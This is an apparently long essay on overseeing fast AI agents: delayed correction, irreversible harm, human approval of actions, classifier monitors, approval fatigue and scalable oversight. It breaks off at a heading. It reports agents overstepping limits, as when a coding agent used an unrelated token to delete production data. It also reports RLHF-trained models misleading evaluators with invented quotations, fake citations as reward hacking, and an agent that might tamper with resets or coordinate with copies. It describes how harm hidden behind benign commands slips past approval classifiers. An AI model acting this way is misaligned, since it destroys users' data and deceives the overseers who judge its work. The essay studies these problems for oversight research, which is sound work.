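Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions an hour and one in 100 is faulty. If each fault costs $1, the expected loss over 48 hours is $480, and the developers can learn from the faults at little cost. But if each fault costs $1 million, the first loss comes after about six minutes, and even instant retraining would not recover it. To bring the expected loss over 48 hours down to $480, the developers would have to reduce the fault rate to one in 100 million decisions before release. Showing with 95% confidence that they had done so would take about 300 million test decisions without a fault, or 34 years at 1,000 decisions an hour.

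The regret bound is much less informative than this arithmetic. With *ρ* at $1 and *k* at 48,000, it allows a regret of about $142 million in the first year, ignoring constant factors. Yet the system makes 8.76 million decisions a year, so at $1 each it could lose at most $8.76 million. At this latency, the bound would exceed the largest possible loss for the first 263 years. Christiano worked through only the case where *k* is 1 and expected longer delays to work in much the same way. The earlier bandit formula for late but labelled rewards, which grows only with the square root of the delay, gives about $650,000 for a year with ten options. Christiano's formula is more useful for identifying the two quantities that matter, the cost of one decision and the number of decisions made before correction.

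### Speed, severity and irreversibility

Fast consequences alone do not invalidate the argument. If a system shows 480 people a wrong caption, the harm is immediate but trivial.

Severe consequences may be manageable too, if they come slowly enough. Suppose each fault puts a machine on a maintenance schedule that will wreck it after 30 days, at a cost of $1 million. If someone notices after 48 hours, the company can correct all 480 schedules and lose almost nothing. If nobody notices until the first machine breaks, the system will have put about 7,200 machines on the wrong schedule.

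Good behaviour later cannot make up for irreversible damage. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that ordinary regret bounds can hide this. If regret grows with the square root of the number of decisions, a system might ruin 100 databases in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in its first million. The number of ruined databases has grown tenfold, even though the average share of decisions that ruin one has fallen from 1% to 0.1%.

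*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, and multiplies the chances of avoiding one at each decision. An agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 0.8% chance of getting through 48,000 steps without a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues, who wrote the paper, want the agent's total risk beyond that of a human mentor to approach zero as the planned run gets longer. They also consider a version that adds up the irreversible damage instead.

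Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking the mentor for help or, in the worst case, be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give an algorithm that meets their goal while asking less and less often, provided that the mentor's way of choosing actions is simple enough to learn and that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. The second condition holds for the file agent only if its description of the situation distinguishes links from folders, which can look alike in a list of files.

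### Four million small mistakes and one large one

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of unwanted trading. Its software did not learn, so the case is relevant here only for its timing. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had copied new code to only seven of its eight order-routing servers. The eighth still contained a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. That function no longer detected when it had filled an order, so when 212 customer orders triggered it, it kept trading and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

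The average loss was about $115 per trade, so almost any single trade would have been a minor mistake. But the server made nearly 1,500 trades a second. Correcting the error took 45 minutes, which would be very fast for retraining an AI model, and in that time the server made 4 million trades.

Knight had several chances to act sooner. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior employees saw the unwanted holdings build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the trading when the account passed that limit, which would have taken less than a second if the holdings grew at a steady rate. Staff then made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there as well. Christiano's argument depends on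 corrections that help, and a correction made in a hurry may not help.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's data in nine seconds because of a single decision. The company's founder, Jer Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

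Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, and PocketOS's most recent other usable copy was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. But the recovery came too late to help that Saturday's customers.

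How someone carries out an action can determine whether it can be undone, and therefore how high the stakes are. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion sent through the company's programming interface took effect at once. Another customer had lost a database that way eleven days before the PocketOS incident. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were permanent and that the 48-hour window covered only the website.

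Others may be less lucky than PocketOS. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server deleted a finished season, and the show could not air.

### Shah's doubts about the assumption

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, summarised Christiano's argument for the Alignment Newsletter. Neither expected the real world to be low-stakes throughout. Christiano assumed low stakes in order to solve an easier part of the problem first. Shah doubted that this assumption divided the problem especially cleanly, and suggested that researchers could just as well assume that the AI system is trying to maximise the true reward.

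Christiano replied that it was unclear what this would mean in a new situation, where several extensions of the reward might fit the training data equally well. Shah answered that one could imagine a reward defined for every possible state of the world, which would leave only one correct extension. This ignores that the system is part of the world and could tamper with its own reward, but Shah thought the low-stakes assumption mostly ignored this too.

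Christiano answered that whether stakes are low is a fact about the environment, so the assumption can be true or false of a real task. Researchers cannot use it to excuse a training method that creates high stakes of its own. Assuming that a system has the right aim, by contrast, assumes part of what training is supposed to achieve. Shah accepted this and revised the opinion accompanying the summary. Shah also liked the low-stakes version because the reward only has to be good enough on the examples that come up in training, not perfect in advance.

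Under this assumption, the system may get time to adjust to each new situation, but its evaluators still have to judge that situation correctly. If they need a month to learn whether a decision was good, a 48-hour cycle helps only if they can predict the decision's effects well.

### Ways to lower the stakes, and what they cost

Developers can sometimes lower the stakes by changing the environment the AI works in. Buhl and colleagues sketch how an AI company might do this for an agent that carries out AI research. For a fixed period, such as 12 hours, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, on a task that would take people one to two weeks. It sends back a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre.

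Buhl and colleagues argue for safety by counting bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and about 10 of them (0.1%) are bad. If a convincing false result requires at least 50 bad actions, one run is very unlikely to produce one. Without the reset, bad actions could add up to 50 over five runs. Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset or coordinate with its copies in other runs. They do not think current techniques make the overall argument strong, and they expect the low-stakes claim to fail for the most dangerous future systems.

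A simulation prevents more harm, because actions in it have no real effects. But building one takes work, and the agent learns from any errors in the simulation. Cursor finds it much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, which is one reason it trains on real users. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano also says that models can sometimes work out that they are in a fake environment, so good behaviour there may not carry over to real use.

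In a staged release, a new version does only a small share of the work at first. If the system in the example starts with 1% of the decisions, it makes about 5 faulty ones in 48 hours instead of 480. However, the launch is slower, and rare faults take a long time to appear. At 10 decisions an hour, a fault that affects one decision in 10,000 occurs about once every six weeks. The new version must also be in real use during the early stages. Knight copied its code over several days, but the trading programme that needed it began only on 1 August, so the early stages could not show how the code would handle the programme's orders.

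An undo function requires backups stored where the command being undone cannot delete them. It also works against the purpose of some actions. The file agent deletes folders because the disk is nearly full, and a deleted folder that remains recoverable on that disk frees no space. Undo also cannot reverse effects outside the system, such as an email that a customer has already read.

Waiting periods delay the moment when an action becomes irreversible, which gives a person or a learned evaluator time to object. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to every deletion. Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so the new rule would have left plenty of time to cancel it. Abdelwahab sums up the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". But customers' automated scripts had relied on commands taking effect immediately.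 A delay also protects only against mistakes that someone notices before it ends. If a program reads a folder once a month, the folder's deletion may go unnoticed for more than 48 hours.

Spending and rate limits cap the damage directly. If Knight's $2 million limit had stopped the trading automatically, the firm would have lost about $140,000, assuming losses were proportional to holdings. Knight already had such automatic stops for some of its other trading. Limits also block legitimate work that exceeds them, and they have to measure the right thing. Crane complained that Railway had no rate limit on destructive operations, but a rate limit would not have stopped a single call, whereas a limit on what the token could do would have. Abdelwahab writes that Railway did offer tokens restricted to one project, but that its setup process did not make this option obvious.

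### The advantage of not waiting

Most of these measures take time or money every day, while the losses they prevent are rare. Tallinn and Ngo argue in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* that competition will therefore favor systems that do not wait for people. Once AI systems make better strategic decisions than people, a system that can act without consulting anyone will be faster than its more closely supervised competitors. They see an early example in high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell far faster than people can follow. These programs can take only a narrow range of predefined actions, but in the Flash Crash of May 2010 they reacted to one another and sent prices crashing within minutes.

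The advantage is larger if other people bear part of the losses. Knight paid heavily for its own mistake, but its trading also moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices. Most of the people harmed by the PocketOS deletion had no say in how the company used its agent.

Tallinn and Ngo think competition need not lead to fully autonomous systems. They propose systems that act only on tasks people give them, while users continually judge a small share of the systems' actions. They admit that this will become harder where systems make decisions much faster than people can follow. They also hope that companies will share data about failures. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, could share records of crashes and driver takeovers, a tiny part of the data their cars collect, without losing much of their competitive advantage.

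Another remedy is to impose the same delay or limit on everyone. Railway's 48-hour rule does this for its customers. None of them can gain time by giving up the delay, although they could move to another provider. In November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, the SEC adopted a rule that requires every broker with direct market access to block orders above preset financial limits. Such a rule removes the advantage of going without controls only if regulators enforce it in time. According to the SEC, Knight had been breaking the rule since at least July 2011, more than a year before its 45 minutes of runaway trading. The order against the firm came 14 months after that trading.

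## Asking a person to approve each action before it runs

Backups, spending limits and waiting periods reduce the harm a bad action can do. A person who has to approve each action can prevent the harm entirely, if the agent waits for an answer and the person recognises the danger. Researchers tried this in 2017 with video games, which they could slow down enough for people to follow. Many coding agents now ask for permission before they run a command, so their users approve actions this way every day.

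### Blocking bad moves in Atari games

An agent that learns by trial and error usually has to try a disastrous action before it learns to avoid it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) set out to train agents that never took such an action, even at the start of training. They called an action catastrophic if the person overseeing the agent considered it unacceptable under any circumstances.

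At each step, the person saw the state of the game and the agent's next move. If the move was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The program recorded these decisions, and the researchers trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate them. The Blocker then took over from the person permanently, and the game returned to full speed. The researchers set the Blocker to err on the side of caution, because blocking a safe move did less harm than missing a catastrophic one.

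Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose one outcome to forbid in each game:

| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

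Two of the researchers spent about 4.5 hours per game blocking actions, and the Blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

The researchers also trained agents that received the penalty but could still make the forbidden moves. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but never stopped causing them completely. In Pong, this was because the agents forgot what they had learned about avoiding forbidden moves. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of making one drifted between one in a billion and three in ten as training continued. Penalties in training therefore did not replace checking each action before it ran.

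Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by playing the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented nearly all deaths for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote chasing it. The Blocker failed there, presumably because the position looked different from the others, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

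The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels for the Blocker's 20,000 training frames. Retraining on the corrected labels cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so a few mistaken human labels had evidently led to most of the deaths. With the improved Blocker, the agent still died about once every 10,000 frames.

For all three games, Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment without being good at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier.

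### How much human time blocking takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend overseeing the agent as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where *t*<sub>human</sub> is the time the person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and *N*<sub>cat</sub> is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 examples were enough. This gives 0.8 × 166 × 120, or 15,936 seconds, which is about 4.4 hours.

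The process took this little time only because the untrained agent kept attempting the forbidden move. Once the agent had learned to attempt it only rarely, the ratio rose to about 100,000. The better an agent behaves, the longer a person has to watch it to see what its mistakes look like. If the researchers had started with an agent that already behaved this well, collecting the same 120 examples to teach the Blocker one very simple rule would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days.

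The file agent is a much worse case. At 120 seconds per action and one vital deletion in 10,000 actions, collecting 120 examples would take 5,000 eight-hour shifts.

Saunders and colleagues also require an environment slow enough for a person to intervene, which they say rules out inherently fast tasks. A computer can often wait for the person's decision, but the agent may then learn too slowly to be useful. They suggest calling the person only when the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation. This saves time, but the program that decides when to call must never classify a new danger as familiar.

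### What Claude Code's users approve

Coding agents face too many situations for developers to test them all beforehand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people therefore have to supervise agents while they work. In its manual mode, Claude Code lets users do this by asking them before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

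Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless. People can also reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous. Users' settings are more informative. 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

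To measure whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, which approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The published totals imply these results:

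| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 (13.6%) of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Combining their refusals would have stopped only six more than the classifier did alone.

The share of dangerous commands that people stopped also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The file agent would reach its fiftieth action in two and a half minutes. But tiredness explains only part of the result, because people let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in the session.

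### How far to trust the comparison

The testers were working on an artificial project and had nothing of their own to protect. People may well read an unfamiliar command more closely when it targets their company's customer database. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study cannot show whether a few people catch such commands reliably or everyone catches them occasionally. Testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth request, which could account for some of the fall from 17% to 5%.

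Anthropic was studying its own product, and published the results as it made the classifier the default for most of its subscribers. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 89% means little without the share of safe commands that Anthropic's classifier blocks.

Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

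A wrong block is usually a minor problem, because the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At a wrong-block rate of 0.4%, the file agent would have about 115 wrong blocks a day and would reach the limit of twenty in roughly four hours.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

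In the earlier post, Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression". Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is compatible with the testers' poor results, because reviewing two important changes a week is very different from reviewing another request after answering fifty.

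### What the text of a command leaves out

Anthropic's classifier is a language model that follows written rules about which actions are dangerous and what counts as the user's permission, whereas the Blocker imitates people's approvals. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because those might bias it towards approval. It first runs a quick check to flag doubtful actions, then a slower one that reasons about them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

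Sometimes neither a person nor a classifier could recognise the danger from the command alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which runs whatever clean-up instructions a project contains. The user sees the same request whether those instructions delete temporary files or the source code and its whole history.

The researchers built 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way, each paired with a harmless version that used the same command. They ran Claude Code's auto mode on them with a classifier model from OpenAI in place of Anthropic's. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmless versions, and harm still occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. Because the researchers hid the harm on purpose, little can be inferred from these figures about how often auto mode fails in ordinary work, but they show the limits of judging a command by its text.

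The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment and lists the files it changed and the connections it tried to make. A language model reads the list, then either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier, harm fell to 6.9% of the dangerous tasks and wrong blocks fell to 2.0% of the twins. The approval itself typically took about three seconds. Caper shows the approver an action's immediate effects before the action becomes final, but it would miss later ones, such as the file agent's billing failure.

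People would probably benefit from such a list too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user switched on automatic approval. In 31, the user approved a request that did not show what the command would do to the files.

Actions can also be dangerous in combination. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a password, writes it into a public file and then publishes the file. Someone who judges each step separately may find nothing wrong until the last one, and by then may have forgotten what the file contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action "may not be located in the action".

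### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people have to approve one request after another. Several studies in 2026 looked for it outside Anthropic.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use coding agents at work and then surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the real figures may be worse. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a fast tool.

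Knowing about the danger does not seem to help much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who knew of none. This gap remained when the researchers allowed for how much people used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to a file were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

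People did much better in an experiment where the requests were fewer and clearer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

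That is more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers, although Yan's participants were judging unwanted actions instead of dangerous commands. There were only 18 requests, and each described the action in plain language. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants had good reason to keep reading, unlike a developer whose agent makes one serious mistake in thousands of commands.

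In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) show how quickly attention can fade after a success. They gave 36 programmers an agent that sometimes wrote code with a fault that the automatic checks did not catch. The programmers found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. When they missed it, they usually still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Some tasks contained an obvious failure instead. Programmers caught a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but a visible mistake seems to make people careful only briefly.

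Programmers also spent longer on the tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault (10.8 minutes) than on those where they missed it (5.8 minutes), though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. In earlier interviews, people said they checked less when they were in a hurry. The programmers in the study didn't have a deadline of a few seconds, so it probably understates how often people miss faults when a fast agent is waiting for an answer.

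Among the 695 failures that *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies, people missed the problem more often than they ran out of time to stop it. Nobody detected the failure in 152 cases, and in 60 it was visible but there was no real chance to stop the action before it took effect. Making an agent wait gives people time to stop an action, but it doesn't help them notice that something is wrong.

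Approvals given without thought also make poor training data. Saunders and colleagues trained the Blocker on their own answers. If developers trained a classifier in the same way on the answers of Anthropic's testers, 86% of the dangerous commands would be labelled "safe". Salerno and colleagues advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of what users really want. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue that an approval step provides no oversight at all if people pass it routinely. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that such arrangements can leave people responsible for harm they had no real power to prevent.

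### Approving a plan instead of its commands

If people cannot stay attentive through hundreds of small requests, developers could ask them to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject plans thirteen times as often as commands, so they evidently engage more with plans. Plans also suit the reasons people give for stepping in. In the survey of 203 developers, 65% said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

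But a rejected plan shows only that the user wanted something different. Anthropic planted its dangerous commands in ordinary permission requests, so its experiment does not show how many people would notice a dangerous step in a plan. Rejection rates also vary between tools. *Waypoint* (2026) cites HULA, a system in which engineers approve a list of proposed file changes before the agent writes any code. The engineers approved 82% of the plans. *Waypoint* also cites evidence that reading a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust. A plan lists the steps the agent intends to take but does not show which of them are based on guesses.

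In the best experiment on the timing of checks, *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents on tasks with many steps, checking the work either only at the end or at a few points along the way. The researchers chose these points with a model that balances the time each check takes against the time lost redoing work after an unnoticed error. With the intermediate checks, people finished 13.5% sooner, and 81% preferred them. These results support a moderate number of checks over a single late one. They are weaker evidence about preventing harm, because the agents' mistakes only wasted time, and the experiment did not include approval of every step.

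Asking fewer questions may not be enough to make people more careful. In another version of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the 18 actions itself, all of them necessary, and passed the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to the participants. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no more than those who had judged all 18. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause much fatigue, so cutting 200 requests to 20 could still help.

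A third group set general rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then blocked about 20 percentage points less than the people who were asked to approve every action. Participants in this group had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

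Approving plans instead of single actions would make the workload manageable for the file agent. If it submitted one plan for each hour of work and an evaluator spent 20 minutes on each, the 24 plans would take eight hours a day, compared with the 960 hours needed to judge every action. But each approval would cover 1,200 actions. An evaluator would probably approve a plan to "delete temporary folders", and the agent could then delete "export_tmp", which holds the customers' contracts. To prevent this, the plan would have to name the folder and describe its contents, so the agent would need to look inside before asking. A program could then block any deletion that was not on the approved list.

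Another way to reduce the number of requests is to let the agent act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where its mistakes cannot damage anything important, and ask for approval only when it needs to act outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. The file agent would benefit less, because its job is to change files on the live server. Its developers could still have a person approve each plan and each irreversible deletion, and leave routine commands to a classifier.

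Many users already seem to be moving from approving each action to watching the agent work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data in which experienced users let more actions run automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every subscription plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so more people will supervise it this way. They are unlikely to interrupt a nine-second deletion in time, though they can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach.

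## AI help for evaluators who are short of time

People who approve an agent's actions while it waits often give each request only a moment. People who judge recorded behaviour for training can take longer, but their time still costs money. Allowing ten minutes instead of three for each of 100,000 verdicts adds nearly 12,000 hours of work. Evaluators therefore often have only a few minutes per item, and they tend to miss errors that take longer to find.

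Fake citations are a simple example, because an answer with invented references looks like a properly sourced one until somebody looks the references up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that this check is expensive and that developers skip it when they collect preferences. Training can then make the problem worse, because it rewards whatever evaluators accept in the time they have.

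Scalable oversight refers to methods for judging AI work that people could not judge well unaided. In three of these methods (recursive reward modelling, written critiques and debate), AI systems help a person who makes the final judgement.

### Convincing errors under a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF, using two tasks with known right answers.

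In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages came from the QuALITY collection and averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. The 35 evaluators, hired online, could consult the passage but had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, an average passage would have taken about 15 minutes to read in full.

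In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write test cases and run the program on them.

The researchers could not train on live human verdicts, so they used substitutes. For the reading task, they tried one reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and another based on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programming task, evaluators in a pilot wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had written them.

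RLHF raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly changed the share that were correct. The evaluators' own mistakes increased:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | All verdicts that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
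| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The evaluators were as careful with the work produced after RLHF as with the work produced before it. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). But the later programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In the reading task, the later model's invented quotations and statistics were more believable.

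Wen and colleagues used one time limit per task, so their results show how accurate people were within that limit, but not how much more time would have helped.

Later work has cast doubt on the training half of the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post that examines the code, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the reading passages were cut so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

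The critics repeated the training for only one of the three settings, reading with general preferences. They gave both models the full passage and used a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they used the newer model with the truncated passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations.

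The evaluators' mistakes remain good evidence that people with three minutes accept many wrong answers. It is less clear whether well-run RLHF makes a model produce more convincing wrong answers. Wen's team told the critics that they deliberately limited the reward model's information because human evaluators also have limited information. A reward model that never sees the passage is much like an evaluator with no time to open it, and the policy learned what such an evaluator rewards. But the evaluators in the study could look things up. The critics do not dispute the general danger, and say that training on users' feedback has already taught released systems to mislead people.

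### Training one helper to judge the next

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks too long or complicated for people to judge alone. People first train an agent on a task they can judge unaided. That agent then helps them judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every reward would take evaluators a very long time. AI helpers could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and people could train each helper on its own small task.

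For the file agent, the first helper might list every program that uses a given folder. People could check its lists for a few hundred folders, taking as long as they needed. After that, an evaluator judging a deletion would start with the list instead of spending most of the 120 seconds compiling it.

The method assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it, as is true of many puzzles. For example, a computer can take a very long time to find a route that visits every point in a network exactly once, but checking a proposed route is quick. Leike and colleagues admit that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may mean working it out again. They expect it to hold for these questions if the system also has to explain its answer.

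Each helper's task must also be simpler and narrower than the task it helps people judge, and together the helpers must cover everything that matters. If no helper checks some aspect of the work, training can push that aspect in any direction. For example, a helper that lists only the currently running programs would leave out the hourly billing program, and the evaluator would approve the move of the invoice templates even faster than before.

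People do a smaller share of the evaluation at each level, which saves time but also means they see less of the work themselves. Leike and colleagues left open whether a helper's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next agent. They suggested using several helpers, or training helpers to look for such mistakes. Their paper is a research plan, so it contains no measurements of the method's accuracy or the time it takes.

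### Pointing out flaws

A written critique is a short comment that points to a possible flaw in a piece of work. It can save time if checking the flaw is easier than finding it. This is often true of code, where a reviewer may need an hour to find a bug but only a minute to confirm it once they know which line it is on.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested model-written critiques of summaries. They trained a language model on critiques written by people and on people's judgements of whether the model's own critiques were helpful. Reviewers then saw a passage, a summary and up to eight of the model's critiques, with the most promising first. They could accept, edit or ignore each critique, and add others.

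Reviewers with this help found about 50% more flaws. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious. To check that reviewers were not just accepting everything on the list, the researchers had some writers plant a flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted reviewers' critiques.

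The reviewers had no time limit, but the researchers recorded how long they took. In an earlier round they also varied the number of critiques shown:

| Help | Minutes per summary | Flaws found per summary | Flaws found per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 | 1.2 |
| 4 critiques | 5.82 | 1.06 | 1.8 |
| 8 critiques | 6.26 | 1.31 | 2.1 |

Eight critiques improved evaluators' work but didn't make them faster. Four may have saved them about half a minute, but that difference could be due to chance. When people compared two summaries instead, critiques made them faster. Critiques written by people also made them more accurate, but the gain in accuracy from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise.

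The researchers also had the model mark the passages that supported its critiques, which saved reviewers a little under a minute. Highlighting the longest stretches of text shared by the critique and the passage saved almost as much. Reviewers evidently spend some of their time finding the right place in the text, and a very simple program can help with that.

### CriticGPT and code review

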